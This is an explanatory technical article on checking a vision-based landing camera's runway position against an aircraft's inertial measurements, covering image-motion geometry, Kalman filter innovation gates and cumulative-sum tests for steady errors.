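# Checking an aircraft's landing camera against the aircraft's own motion during approach

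## What does a landing camera report, and what would make its report impossible?

Vision-based landing uses an onboard camera to find an aircraft's position relative to the runway. A machine-learning model locates the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation converts that location into the aircraft's position. Pilots or an autopilot can use this position alongside radio and satellite guidance, or instead of it. The model sometimes mislocates the runway because of fog, an unfamiliar scene or deliberate deception, so engineers look for ways to check a position before the aircraft acts on it. One family of checks relies on the aircraft's motion. An airliner weighs tens of tonnes and changes speed and direction gradually, and its sensors measure each change. If two positions calculated from the images imply a movement that the aircraft did not make, at least one of them is wrong.

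### Why landing cameras are wanted

Airliners landing on instruments mostly follow either the instrument landing system (ILS), which sends radio beams from transmitters beside the runway, or satellite navigation such as GPS, which uses a receiver, a stored path and correction signals. Aviation is coming to depend more on satellites. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is replacing some of its older radio beacons with GPS-based procedures, according to its *Section 1. Navigation Aids*.

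Satellite signals are weak, and interference with them has become common. Jamming drowns out the signal, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing broadcasts a counterfeit signal, so the receiver computes a false position, sometimes with no warning in the cockpit. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 67% more reports of jamming in 2025 than in 2023, and 193% more of spoofing. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) puts the number of GPS signal losses at about 1.5 million over some 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025. Crews can lose satellite-based landing guidance, among other functions. In a significant number of cases, receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover, so an aircraft that meets interference en route may still lack GPS when it lands. Interference also affects aircraft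 landing at large airports. *Dozens of planes lose GPS near Schiphol in jamming attack* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that seven aircraft had navigation problems while landing at Amsterdam on 9 November, during about 20 minutes of jamming, though all seven landed safely.

A camera needs no radio signal, which makes it an obvious backup for satellite navigation. In *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, Thys, Macabiau and colleagues propose running two navigation solutions side by side. One combines satellite and inertial data. The other combines data from the camera, inertial sensors and a barometric altimeter. The aircraft uses the first until satellite service fails, then switches to the second. After the switch, there is no satellite position to check the camera's output against, so it has to be checked against the inertial sensors, the altimeter and the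 camera's earlier images.

### The shape of an approach

The FAA manual for pilots gives 3 degrees above the horizontal as the normal angle of an ILS glide path. An airliner flies down this path at roughly 70 m/s (136 knots), so it descends at 70 × sin 3°, or about 3.7 m/s (720 feet per minute).

The final segment begins about 7 nautical miles (13 km) from the runway threshold, and safety engineers use 150 seconds as the standard duration of the approach. At a steady 70 m/s on a 3-degree path, an aircraft covers 10.5 km in that time and descends about 550 m. A camera becomes useful somewhat later. The Airbus landing images described below start about 6,000 m from the threshold, where the same aircraft is about 310 m up and has about 85 seconds left to fly.

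In a tenth of a second the same aircraft moves 7 m forward and 37 cm down.

### From image to position

*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) describes an Airbus system that uses a neural network from the YOLO family, a line of fast object detectors. The network takes in one image and marks the four corners, or keypoints, of each runway in view. It also estimates the uncertainty of each keypoint as an ellipse that should contain the true corner 95% of the time.

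Aeronautical databases hold the real coordinates of the same corners. A solver searches for the camera's pose, meaning its position and orientation together, from which the known corners would appear where the network marked them. Engineers call this the Perspective-n-Point problem:

$$(\hat{R},\hat{t})=\arg\min_{R,t}\sum_k \left(\hat{y}_k-\pi(X_k,R,t)\right)^{\top}\Sigma_k^{-1}\left(\hat{y}_k-\pi(X_k,R,t)\right)$$

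Here $X_k$ is the real position of corner $k$, and $\pi(X_k,R,t)$ is the point in the image where a camera with orientation $R$ and position $t$ would see it. The network marks the corner at $\hat{y}_k$. The matrix $\Sigma_k$ describes the uncertainty of that mark, so corners with less certain marks count for less.

Four corners give eight numbers, two for each corner, and a pose has six unknowns. If the aircraft's inertial system supplies the orientation, only the three unknowns of position remain, and two corners are enough. This method is more robust, but the camera no longer produces its own estimate of orientation, which a check could have compared with the gyroscopes.

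The system computes each position from a single image. The Airbus team left out smoothing and tracking because the filter that receives the positions assumes that their errors are unrelated from one moment to the next. As a result, nothing in the camera system itself prevents one position from being far from the last. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) tests a pipeline in which the detector may find several candidate runways, and the system keeps the one with the highest confidence score. A change in the image can give a different candidate the highest score, which makes the estimated position jump.

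Even without such a flip, the errors can be large. On 1,000 images from a dataset of runway approaches, Theau and Ducoffe found a median position error of 201 m, a relative error of 5.9%. When they gave the solver the true corners instead of the detected ones, the median was still about 70 m. Distance is the hardest thing to measure with a single camera because it must be inferred largely from the runway's apparent size. At 6,000 m, a 1% error in that size puts the estimated position off by about 60 m.

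### The inertial unit and the filter

An inertial measurement unit (IMU) contains gyroscopes, which measure how fast the aircraft is rotating, and accelerometers, which measure specific force, meaning acceleration without gravity. A computer adds up these measurements from a known starting point to obtain the changes in orientation, speed and position, without any signal from outside the aircraft. The results drift because measurement errors add up too. A constant accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² shifts the computed position by a twentieth of a millimetre over a tenth of a second, but by 18 m over a minute. An IMU therefore measures sudden movements very well but slow ones poorly.

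A Kalman filter is an algorithm that combines data from the IMU and the camera. It estimates the aircraft's position, speed and orientation, and the uncertainty of each. Between images, it updates these estimates using the IMU. When the camera reports a position, the filter shifts its estimate towards that position, and the shift is larger when the camera's stated uncertainty is smaller.

A filter that weights the camera's positions by their stated uncertainty is only as reliable as that uncertainty. In fog at Charlotte Douglas International Airport, conditions unlike those in its training data, the Airbus model failed in several frames, and its uncertainty estimates did not consistently reflect the failure. A filter relying on those estimates would give bad positions too much weight. Klushyn and colleagues conclude that a safe system needs a further mechanism, and they list navigation-level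 integrity checks as one candidate.

### An impossible report

Suppose the camera reports a height of 200 m and, a tenth of a second later, 195 m. The aircraft would be descending at 50 m/s, more than thirteen times the normal rate. To drop 5 m in that time from a normal descent, it would have to accelerate downwards at about 930 m/s², over ninety times gravity. No airliner could survive this, and the accelerometers would record nothing close to it.

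So the aircraft did not make the movement. It actually came down about 0.37 m, so the errors in the two heights differ by about 4.6 m, and at least one of the heights is wrong by 2.3 m or more. We can't tell which from the pair alone.

The jump doesn't indicate an attack either. If a 201 m error, the median in Theau and Ducoffe's test, lay entirely along the line of sight to the runway, it would change the height by about 10.5 m on a 3-degree path. A 5 m difference could therefore be ordinary noise. Successive images look almost alike, so their errors will often be similar, and such jumps should be rarer than the single-image figure suggests. A check that treated every physically impossible jump as a fault could still discard many usable positions. A practical check has to compare the size of the disagreement with the combined uncertainty of the camera and the prediction.

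The time interval also matters. If the same 4.6 m discrepancy builds up over ten seconds, it implies an extra vertical speed of less than half a metre per second, which is normal for an aircraft on approach.

### What to compare the report with

The example compared the camera's output with the aircraft's motion as measured by its inertial measurement unit (IMU). Because the comparison uses that aircraft's actual motion on that flight, it remains valid in rough air or when the crew abandons a landing. If the aircraft lurches, the IMU measures the lurch, and a correct position estimate from the camera should change with it. With a suitable camera model, the same measurements also predict where the runway should appear in the next image.

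Normal flying practice provides a different standard. The Flight Safety Foundation recommends a sink rate of no more than 1,000 feet per minute (5.1 m/s) unless the crew has held a special briefing. Theau and Ducoffe note that airliners rarely bank beyond 30 degrees. If the camera implies a descent of 7 m/s, that exceeds the recommended limit but is physically possible. The aircraft may really be descending too fast, in which case the camera is right and the crew urgently needs to know. An unusual approach is therefore a weak reason to discard the camera's output, though it does justify checking the camera more closely.

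Another check is to compare the runway's corners with their positions in earlier frames. As the aircraft approaches, the corners should spread apart smoothly in the image. If three of them continue on their course while the fourth jumps 30 pixels sideways, the solver may still return a believable position, because it spreads the error over all four. Comparing frames reveals the jump, and it also reveals when a detector switches to a parallel runway halfway down the approach. However, this check relies on the earlier frames being correct. If the camera picked the wrong runway at the start, the corners will still move smoothly and the check will miss the error.

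The comparisons can give different results for the same approach. If an aircraft has levelled off but its camera still shows a descent of 3.7 m/s, that descent matches normal practice and the runway grows smoothly from frame to frame, so only the inertial measurements contradict the camera.

### Faults, attacks and the two errors of a check

Thys and colleagues identify two ways the scene can cause a properly working camera system to report a false position, even without an attacker. The system can pick out a feature that does not belong to the intended runway, or it can match a feature to the wrong real-world coordinates. An attacker would try to cause similar errors on purpose.

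An attacker with access to the aircraft's systems could alter the camera's images or the data computed from them. An attacker without that access could only change what the camera sees, using physical objects or light in the scene. That change has to keep working as the aircraft gets closer and the viewing angle shifts, whereas an attacker with access to the systems could in principle alter each frame separately. Much of the research on deceiving vision models addresses neither case very directly. As Theau and Ducoffe point out, it has focused on small pixel changes in isolated image-classification tasks, which don't involve consistency over time.

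A check on the camera's position can discard a correct output, which is a false rejection, or accept a dangerously wrong one, which is a missed detection. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. For example, suppose a camera's height errors are independent from image to image and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m. The check compares the change in height between two images with the change that the IMU predicts. If it allows them to differ by up to 2 m, it rejects about 16% of pairs even when nothing is wrong. If it allows 6 m, it rejects only about one pair in 45,000, but it also accepts the 5 m jump from the earlier example.

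The two errors also cause different harm. After a false rejection, the aircraft has to continue for a time without the camera, and if rejections persist, the crew may lose guidance. Thys and colleagues observe that crews can often manage a loss of guidance in the final seconds by looking out of the window. A missed detection is worse in this respect because the crew still has guidance and may have no reason to doubt it.

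## How do the aircraft's measured motions predict where the runway must appear next?

A runway corner stays fixed on the ground, but its position in the image changes as the camera turns and travels. The aircraft's inertial sensors measure the turning directly and help to track the travel. Simple geometry uses these two motions to predict where each corner should appear in the next image, and a check can compare that prediction with the position the vision model marks.

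### The image motion of a fixed point

The pinhole model treats the camera as a single point through which all light passes on its way to a flat image. Let $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ be the position of a ground point measured from the camera, with $X$ to the right, $Y$ downwards and $Z$ forwards along the line in which the lens points. The image of the point lies at

$$x=f\frac{X}{Z},\qquad y=f\frac{Y}{Z}$$

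Here $x$ and $y$ are distances from the centre of the image and $f$ is the focal length, all in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an object one metre wide and 2,000 m away covers one pixel.

When the camera moves, a stationary point moves the opposite way relative to it. *OWL* (2026), a paper on machine perception during motion, gives the standard equation for this relative velocity:

$$\mathbf{V}_F=-\mathbf{t}-\boldsymbol{\Omega}\times\mathbf{r}$$

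The vector $\mathbf{r}$ is the position of the point relative to the camera, $\mathbf{t}$ is the camera's velocity and $\boldsymbol{\Omega}$ is its rotation rate. Differentiating $x$ and $y$ with respect to time and substituting this velocity gives the motion in the image. Dinaux, Wessendorp and colleagues (2021), in *FAITH*, a method for finding a small drone's course, set out the result, which goes back to a 1980 paper by Longuet-Higgins and Prazdny. In pixels per second, it is

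$$\dot{x}=\underbrace{\frac{xV_z-fV_x}{Z}}_{\text{translation}}+\underbrace{\frac{xy}{f}\,\omega_x-\left(f+\frac{x^2}{f}\right)\omega_y+y\,\omega_z}_{\text{rotation}}$$

$$\dot{y}=\underbrace{\frac{yV_z-fV_y}{Z}}_{\text{translation}}+\underbrace{\left(f+\frac{y^2}{f}\right)\omega_x-\frac{xy}{f}\,\omega_y-x\,\omega_z}_{\text{rotation}}$$

$V_x$, $V_y$ and $V_z$ are the camera's speeds to the right, downwards and forwards, and $\omega_x$, $\omega_y$ and $\omega_z$ are its rotation rates about the same axes. If the camera looks straight ahead, these are the aircraft's pitch, yaw and roll rates.

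The distance $Z$ appears only in the translational part. When a camera turns, a point twice as far away moves past it twice as fast in metres per second, so its shift in the image is the same, whereas sideways travel shifts near points more than distant ones. The rotational part can therefore be calculated from the gyroscopes and the focal length alone, but the translational part also requires the aircraft's velocity and the distance to the point.

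### Removing the rotation

Since range has no effect on the rotational part, a computer can cancel it without knowing anything about the scene. Poling and Lerman (2015), in *Enhancing Feature Tracking With Gyro Regularization*, describe the calculation for a gyroscope fixed to a camera. The computer adds up the measured rates between two images to obtain a rotation matrix $R$, here expressed in the camera's axes. If the camera has only turned, a point at $\mathbf{x}_0$ in the first image appears in the second at

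$$\mathbf{x}_1 = KRK^{-1}\mathbf{x}_0$$

up to an overall scale. The matrix $K$ holds the focal length and the position of the image centre, and each $\mathbf{x}$ is a point's two pixel coordinates followed by a 1. Applying the same shift in reverse leaves only the motion caused by travel. Dinaux and colleagues do this with a drone's IMU before they estimate its course, because the rotational part contains no information about where the drone is heading.

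Rotation often moves the image from a hand-held camera far more than anything else does. Poling and Lerman calculate that a phone shaken at 350 degrees a second can shift the picture by up to 23% of its diagonal between frames, at 30 frames a second. An object 50 feet (15 m) away would have to move at about 320 km/h to produce a comparable shift. Their prediction therefore ignores translation. A landing check can't ignore it, because translation makes the runway grow in the image as the aircraft approaches.

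### The point of expansion and the time to contact

Once the computer has removed the rotation, the remaining motion forms a simple pattern. One point in the image stays still, at

$$x_e=f\frac{V_x}{V_z},\qquad y_e=f\frac{V_y}{V_z}$$

and all the others move directly away from it:

$$\dot{x}=(x-x_e)\frac{V_z}{Z},\qquad \dot{y}=(y-y_e)\frac{V_z}{Z}$$

The point of expansion marks the direction in which the aircraft is travelling, which may not be where its nose points. In a crosswind the nose points partly into the wind, but the point of expansion still lies on the spot where the present course meets the ground. If an aircraft levels off from a 3-degree descent, the point rises 3 degrees to the horizon, or 105 pixels at a focal length of 2,000 pixels.

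The factor $V_z/Z$ sets how fast the pattern spreads. Its inverse, $\tau=Z/V_z$, is the time to contact, meaning the time until the camera draws level with the point if its speed stays the same. The camera can measure it from the growth of the runway. A runway of true width $W$ has an image width of $w=fW/Z$, so

$$\frac{w}{\dot{w}}=\frac{Z}{V_z}=\tau$$

Neither the focal length nor the true width appears in the result. The camera can therefore estimate the time to contact without a runway database, but it cannot distinguish a 45 m wide runway 2 km away, approached at 70 m/s, from a 22.5 m wide runway 1 km away, approached at 35 m/s. A speed measurement from the navigation system distinguishes the two cases.

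Psychologists studied this pattern long before there were landing cameras, to find out how pilots land by eye. *Parallax and Perspective During Aircraft Landings* (Gibson, Olum and Rosenblatt, 1955) is an early treatment. *Information Available from Natural Cues During Final Approach and Landing* (Havron, 1962), written for the US Federal Aviation Agency, imagined a perfect machine that could detect any movement of the ground and compare it with a stored programme of expected rates. A motion check on a landing camera is close to this. Human pilots do much worse than Havron's machine would. Havron calculated that on a 3-degree approach, the area in which pilots see no movement is a thin inverted horseshoe, mostly beyond the point of expansion.

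*Experiments on Aim Point Estimation at Various Rates of Closure*, by Palmer at NASA's Ames Research Center, tested eight men with a field of spreading dots that simulated a vertical descent, with times to contact from 60 seconds down to 3.75. The men's errors grew in proportion to the size of the area in which the dots moved more slowly than about 10 minutes of arc per second. On a 3-degree approach 30 seconds from contact, such an area covers the whole runway. Palmer concluded that the spreading motion seemed to be of marginal use as a cue until the last few thousand feet.

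The point of expansion is also hard to locate with a camera. Dinaux and colleagues' method had an average error of 4.8 degrees in simulation and 10.1 degrees on recorded indoor drone flights. Their sensor had only 240 by 180 pixels, so a landing camera should be more accurate, but even the smaller error is larger than the angle of a normal glide path. For a runway whose corners are in a database, it makes more sense to predict where each corner will appear than to estimate the aircraft's course from the image and check that.

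### A runway 2 km away

For example, an aircraft flying at 70 m/s might carry a camera that has a focal length of 2,000 pixels and records 30 frames a second. If the threshold of a 45 m wide runway is 2 km ahead, it appears 45 pixels wide near the centre of the image.

Suppose the aircraft yaws at 3 degrees a second, or 0.052 radians a second. The runway then moves across the image at 2,000 × 0.052, or about 105 pixels a second, which is 3.5 pixels per frame. If the vision model places each corner to within half a pixel, this shift is detectable between consecutive frames. If the gyroscopes measure the yaw but the corners stay still in the image, a single pair of frames is enough to show that something is wrong.

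The closing motion is far smaller. The threshold is 45 pixels wide and widens at 45 × 70 / 2,000, or about 1.6 pixels a second. That is 0.05 pixels per frame, a tenth of the half-pixel error. The time to contact is 2,000 / 70, or 29 seconds, which is close to Palmer's 30-second case. If the aircraft is aiming at a point 300 m beyond the threshold, each threshold corner moves about one pixel a second, or less than 2 minutes of arc per second, which is too slow for a pilot to see.

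Speeds across the line of sight are easier to detect. At this range and focal length, each metre per second sideways or vertically moves the runway in the image by one pixel a second. In the earlier example, where the aircraft has levelled off but its camera still shows a descent of 3.7 m/s, the predicted and marked corners separate at 3.7 pixels a second, or 0.12 pixels per frame, so the disagreement becomes clear after about a second. This works only if the gyroscopes are accurate, because an error of 0.1 degrees a second in the pitch rate moves the prediction by 3.5 pixels a second and could hide nearly all of the difference.

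Rotation can also disturb the measured width. If the aircraft is pointing 10 degrees away from the runway to counter a crosswind, the runway lies about 350 pixels from the centre of the image. The flat image stretches objects more near its edges, so a yaw of 3 degrees a second changes the runway's apparent width by more than 0.8 pixels a second, half the growth caused by the approach. The computer has to remove the effect of rotation before it can infer anything from the runway's growth in the image.

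A check can therefore test rotation frame by frame, but at this range it has to test translation over seconds. A longer lens enlarges both motions in the image, making them easier to distinguish from measurement noise. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) uses an example camera with a focal length of about 7,350 pixels. With that camera, the same runway would be 165 pixels wide and would widen by 0.19 pixels per frame. Getting closer helps more. At 500 m from the threshold, with the 2,000-pixel focal length, the runway is 180 pixels wide and widens by 0.84 pixels per frame, so the closing motion shows up within a frame or two.

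### Why successive positions make a poor check

A simpler check would subtract one camera position from the next, divide by the time between them, and compare the result with the aircraft's speed. At long range this fails even when the camera is working properly. The range calculated from the runway's width is $Z=fW/w$, so a small width error $\delta w$ causes a range error of about

$$\delta Z\approx\frac{Z^2}{fW}\,\delta w$$

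In the example, a width error of half a pixel changes the range by 22 m. If two good frames a tenth of a second apart each have an independent error of this typical size, the difference between their ranges will typically be wrong by √2 × 22, or 31 m, while the aircraft moves only 7 m. The speed calculated from the two frames will therefore be wrong by about 300 m/s, more than four times the aircraft's real speed.

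Waiting longer between the two frames reduces the error, as these figures for the same approach show:

| Time between frames | Growth in runway width | Typical error in calculated speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.16 pixels | 310 m/s |
| 1 s | 1.6 pixels | 30 m/s |
| 5 s | 9.5 pixels | 5 m/s |
| 10 s | 24 pixels | 2.4 m/s |

Even with the long lens in Bruvik and colleagues' example, the speed error over a tenth of a second would be about 86 m/s. Many vision systems also have much larger position errors than the 22 m used here, which corresponds to half a pixel at 2 km. Theau and Ducoffe measured a median error of 201 m, nine times as large.

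Differencing positions raises alarms over harmless noise, but it also overlooks steady errors. If the model makes the runway half a pixel too wide in every frame, the calculated range is 22 m too short throughout. Yet the speed calculated over one second is 68.5 m/s instead of 70, a difference no practical check would reject. Any check that compares each image only with the one before it would miss this constant error, whether it compares positions or pixels.

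Noise is less of a problem if the check compares positions in pixels rather than metres. If the model marks near and distant corners equally well, its error in pixels is the same at any range. However, the range error caused by a half-pixel corner error grows with the square of the distance, from 1.4 m at 500 m to 89 m at 4 km. A limit in pixels can therefore stay much the same along the approach, while a limit in metres would have to change constantly.

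The algorithm in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) checks a single image. It uses the pose that the solver found to project the real runway points back into the image, then compares their pixel positions with the points marked in the image. A motion check can do the same with a pose predicted from the inertial measurements.

A Kalman filter can also work with positions, because it doesn't need to calculate speed from pairs of them. The Airbus system of Klushyn and colleagues feeds an extended Kalman filter, a version that handles nonlinear relationships such as perspective. The system must supply each position with a covariance, a matrix describing the size of its errors and how they are linked. The filter's decision depends on the size of the innovation (the difference between the measurement and the prediction) relative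 to its expected size. If the covariance correctly gives a range uncertainty of 22 m, a 31 m disagreement is unremarkable.

### Predicting the runway from the aircraft's state

Over several seconds, the range changes too much to use fixed values in the image-motion equations. The navigation computer can instead keep updating the aircraft's whole state and use it to recalculate where the runway should appear in each image. *Infrared-Inertial Navigation for Commercial Aircraft Precision Landing* (2019) describes a system tested on data from a Y-12F aircraft landing at Pucheng in China. The IMU supplied 100 measurements a second and the infrared camera supplied 24 images a second, or about four inertial measurements per image.

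The system converts the surveyed longitude, latitude and height of points on the runway to coordinates fixed to the Earth, then to coordinates centred on the aircraft's IMU, then to the axes of the aircraft's body, and then to those of the camera. The pinhole model turns these into pixels, producing a synthetic runway where the real one should appear. The system also calculates how far an error in each component of position and orientation would move the predicted pixels, because both the prediction and the camera's measurements are uncertain. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, who used data from a modified Y-12 at the same airport, note in *A Robust and Real-time Visual-Inertial Pose Estimation for Fixed-wing Aircraft Landing* that inertial drift keeps the projected runway from lining up with the real one.

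Both Y-12 systems use the predicted runway position to decide which part of the image to search. This saves computing time, but it could weaken a check of the camera against the aircraft's motion. A detector that searches only near the predicted position is unlikely to find a runway anywhere else, so its agreement with the prediction is weaker evidence that either is correct.

In *A vision-based control solution for autonomous approach and landing of an airliner*, Kraïem, Cassaro and colleagues limit this dependence by using a visual tracker to follow the search region from image to image. Their system, tested on a simulated Boeing 747, does not normally use the aircraft's estimated position for this, because that would correlate the camera's measurements with the estimate they are meant to correct. Some dependence remains, because the system periodically compares the tracked region with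 one calculated from the estimated state and restarts from the calculated region if the two differ significantly. An extended Kalman filter predicts the runway's centreline from the coordinates of the two thresholds and compares it with the detected line. In simulated landings at Toulouse, the lateral error had a standard deviation of about 0.1 m, and the vertical error averaged 0.8 m.

### What the prediction needs

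All these calculations depend on details of the installation. A mistake in one of those details puts the predicted runway in the wrong place, and the check may then incorrectly flag an error in the camera's vision model.

Calibrating the camera gives its focal length, image centre and lens distortion. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calibrated even the virtual cameras in *PASS*, a simulator for developing safety checks on camera-guided approaches, by viewing a virtual chessboard from many angles. They obtained a focal length of about 960 pixels, with an average error of 0.54 pixels between observed and calculated points. In the 2 km example, a 1% error in focal length changes the predicted effect of the yaw by only 0.035 pixels per frame, but changes the range calculated from the runway's width by 20 m.

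The mounting angle relates the camera's axes to those of the IMU. The reference camera in the simulator of Zhu and colleagues points about 7 degrees below the aircraft's forward axis. An error of 0.1 degrees in the stored angle shifts the entire predicted runway by 3.5 pixels, as much as moving a runway 2 km away sideways by 3.5 m. The shift is nearly the same in every image, so it largely cancels when a check compares consecutive frames, but not when the computer projects the runway from the aircraft's state.

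The camera also sits some distance from the IMU. Zhu and colleagues place theirs half a metre ahead of the origin of the aircraft's axes, but in a large aircraft the distance could be much greater. If the camera is 10 m ahead of the IMU, a yaw of 3 degrees a second moves it sideways at about 0.5 m/s while the IMU rotates in place. This sideways motion adds half a pixel a second to the runway's movement in the image at 2 km, and 5 pixels a second at 200 m. To calculate the offset, the Y-12F team measured the positions of both instruments with a total station, a surveyor's instrument.

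Finally, the camera and the IMU need synchronised clocks. Image processing takes time, and the aircraft has moved by the time the result reaches the filter, so the computer has to compare the result with the aircraft's state when the camera took the picture. Kraïem and colleagues describe an earlier European and Japanese project, VISION, that used the camera's trigger signal to correct for this delay. During a steady yaw of 3 degrees a second, a timing error of 10 milliseconds causes an error of 0.03 degrees in the orientation and about one pixel in the predicted runway position. It would hardly affect a comparison of consecutive frames, because the aircraft rotates by the same amount between each pair. In turbulence the rotation rates change from frame to frame, so the timing error disturbs that comparison too.

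## How does a navigation filter decide to reject a camera measurement?

The predicted and marked positions of a runway corner never match exactly, so a Kalman filter has to test whether a disagreement is too large to be ordinary noise. The test uses the same uncertainties that the filter uses to combine the camera with the IMU. The filter rejects measurements that fall outside a limit, called a gate, and uses the rest.

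### One cycle of the filter

The filter's state, $\hat{x}$, contains its estimates of position, speed and orientation. Many designs also include the biases (steady errors) of the gyroscopes and accelerometers. The matrix $P$ is the covariance of the state.

Each cycle starts by moving the state forward with the IMU's measurements, $u$:

$$\hat{x}^-=f(\hat{x},u),\qquad P^-=\Phi P\Phi^{\top}+Q$$

The function $f$ applies the measured rotation and acceleration to the old state, and the minus sign marks values that the new image has not yet corrected. The matrix $\Phi$ describes how existing errors change over the step. For example, a speed error of 0.1 m/s adds a centimetre to the position error in a tenth of a second. The matrix $Q$ adds uncertainty from sensor noise and from any motion the model leaves out.

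When an image arrives, the computer projects the known runway points into it from the predicted state. It subtracts these predicted pixel positions, $h(\hat{x}^-)$, from the marked ones, $z$. The difference is the innovation, $\nu$, and its expected covariance is $S$:

$$\nu=z-h(\hat{x}^-),\qquad S=HP^-H^{\top}+V$$

$H$ holds the number of pixels by which each point moves for a small change in each item of the state, so $HP^-H^{\top}$ is the uncertainty of the prediction in pixels. $V$ is the covariance of the vision model's marks. The filter then calculates the normalised square of the innovation:

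$$\gamma=\nu^{\top}S^{-1}\nu$$

For a single number, $\gamma$ is the innovation squared divided by its variance, so a $\gamma$ of 9 means a disagreement of three standard deviations. If the errors follow bell curves of the stated widths, $\gamma$ follows a chi-square distribution, whose shape depends only on how many numbers the measurement contains. A measurement of one corner contains two pixel coordinates, so the probability that a correct measurement's $\gamma$ exceeds a limit $L$ is $e^{-L/2}$. A limit of 9.21 therefore rejects 1% of correct measurements. Designers choose an acceptable rate of false rejection and calculate the limit from it.

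If $\gamma$ is within the limit, the filter corrects the state and reduces its uncertainty:

$$K=P^-H^{\top}S^{-1},\qquad \hat{x}=\hat{x}^-+K\nu,\qquad P=P^--KSK^{\top}$$

The gain, $K$, is larger when the prediction is uncertain and the camera is precise. If $\gamma$ exceeds the limit, the filter skips the correction and keeps the state it predicted from the IMU data.

The same test works for other kinds of camera output. Thys and colleagues give their filter the line of sight to each landmark. Klushyn and colleagues supply a computed position, which has three coordinates and so needs a different chi-square limit.

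### A corner 2 km away

Take the earlier example of a runway 2 km away and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, where a movement of one metre sideways or vertically shifts the runway by one pixel. Suppose the predicted position has a standard deviation of 1.5 m sideways and 0.5 m vertically, and the orientation is exact. The vision model marks a corner with a standard deviation of half a pixel in each direction. Then

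$$S=\begin{pmatrix}2.25&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

If the model marks the corner 3 pixels to the right of the prediction and 1 pixel below it, $\gamma$ is 9/2.5 + 1/0.5, or 5.6, and the filter accepts the measurement. If the mark is 1 pixel to the right and 3 below, $\gamma$ is 1/2.5 + 9/0.5, or 18.4, and the filter rejects it. Both marks are 3.2 pixels from the prediction, but the filter's estimate of height is more certain than its estimate of sideways position, so a vertical disagreement raises $\gamma$ more than a sideways one of the same size.

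Accepting the mark moves the estimated position sideways by 2.7 m, because the sideways gain is 2.25/2.5, or 0.9. If the mark is wrong, most of its error enters the navigation solution.

With several corners, $S$ also has to describe the errors that they share. A wrong position or orientation shifts all the corners together, whereas the vision model may misplace just one. Consider only the horizontal coordinates of the two threshold corners, and leave aside any uncertainty in range:

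$$S=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&2.25\\2.25&2.5\end{pmatrix}$$

If both marks are 2 pixels to the right, $\gamma$ is only 1.7, because an ordinary error in the aircraft's position explains the shift. If one mark is 2 pixels to the right and the other 2 pixels to the left, $\gamma$ is 32, because that change in width would correspond to a range error of more than 160 m. A filter that left out the off-diagonal terms would calculate 3.2 in both cases and accept both.

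### When the stated uncertainty is wrong

The test depends on the vision system supplying a realistic $V$. According to PX4's *Vision Target Estimator Deep Dive*, a guide to open-source software that lands drones on a marked pad, the filter rejects healthy measurements if the stated noise is too small and accepts corrupted ones if it is too large.

In the example, raising the stated error from half a pixel to 2 pixels reduces the rejected mark's $\gamma$ from 18.4 to 2.3, so the filter now accepts it. The vertical gain also falls, from 0.5 to 0.06, so the 3-pixel error moves the height estimate by less than 0.2 m. One such measurement does little harm, but a long series with the same error would gradually pull the estimate away from the true height. Klushyn and colleagues point out that overstating the error also makes good camera measurements contribute less.

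PX4 guards against overconfidence by setting a minimum standard deviation for each sensor, which defaults to 0.10 m for the camera's position. Its guide recommends correcting this minimum before changing the gate. If a designer enters 1 cm for a camera that is accurate only to 10 cm, the filter rejects most measurements because of ordinary noise, and the few that pass make the estimate overshoot.

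Some recent filters reduce the weight of a suspect measurement instead of discarding it. In *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026), a neural network estimates a spacecraft's rotation and direction of travel from images. If $\gamma$ exceeds its limit $L$, the filter enlarges the measurement's covariance:

$$\tilde{V}=\max\left(1,\frac{\gamma}{L}\right)V$$

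In the runway example, this rule gives full weight to purely vertical errors of up to 2.1 pixels, which move the height estimate by at most 1.1 m. A 3-pixel error moves it by 1.0 m and a 10-pixel error by 0.4 m. An ordinary gate would leave the estimate unchanged in both of these cases.

*A hybrid navigation control solution for autonomous approach and landing* (Öman Lundin, Kraïem and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar choice for averaging the errors of radio distance measurements. A soft gate lets a suspect value change the average slowly, while a hard gate excludes it. For a landing camera, a soft gate means that correct images always have some influence, even if the filter has drifted. However, it also lets a false runway distort the estimate for as long as the camera reports it.

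### Small errors that last

A gate that tests one image at a time catches large jumps well, but a small steady error can pass it for a long time. This happened with satellite positions, rather than camera measurements, during a real drone landing recorded in PX4's flight logs. The positions differed from the filter's estimate by a steady 0.18 m north, 0.22 m east and 0.38 m down. The gate accepted nearly all of them because their stated uncertainty was large enough to cover the difference.

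Evidence of a steady error builds up over many images, so a check can add up the innovations. Let $r_k$ be the innovation in image $k$ divided by its standard deviation. A window test adds $r_k$ over a fixed number of images and compares the total with a limit. A cumulative-sum test has no fixed window. It keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

$$g_k=\max(0,\;g_{k-1}+r_k-\kappa)$$

The allowance $\kappa$ makes the total $g_k$ fall back toward zero when the errors are random, and the test raises an alarm when $g_k$ exceeds a limit. A second total tracks errors in the opposite direction.

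The table compares the average time each test takes to detect a steady error at ten images a second. The single-image gate is at 3.07 standard deviations, the window test uses successive blocks of ten images, and the cumulative test has an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5. With these settings, each test raises a false alarm about once in 465 images. An airliner would need much stricter limits, which would make detection slower.

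| Steady error, in standard deviations | Single image | Block of ten images | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 s | 4.2 s | 3.8 s |
| 1 | 5.2 s | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| 2 | 0.7 s | 1.0 s | 0.4 s |
| 4 | 0.1 s | 1.0 s | 0.2 s |

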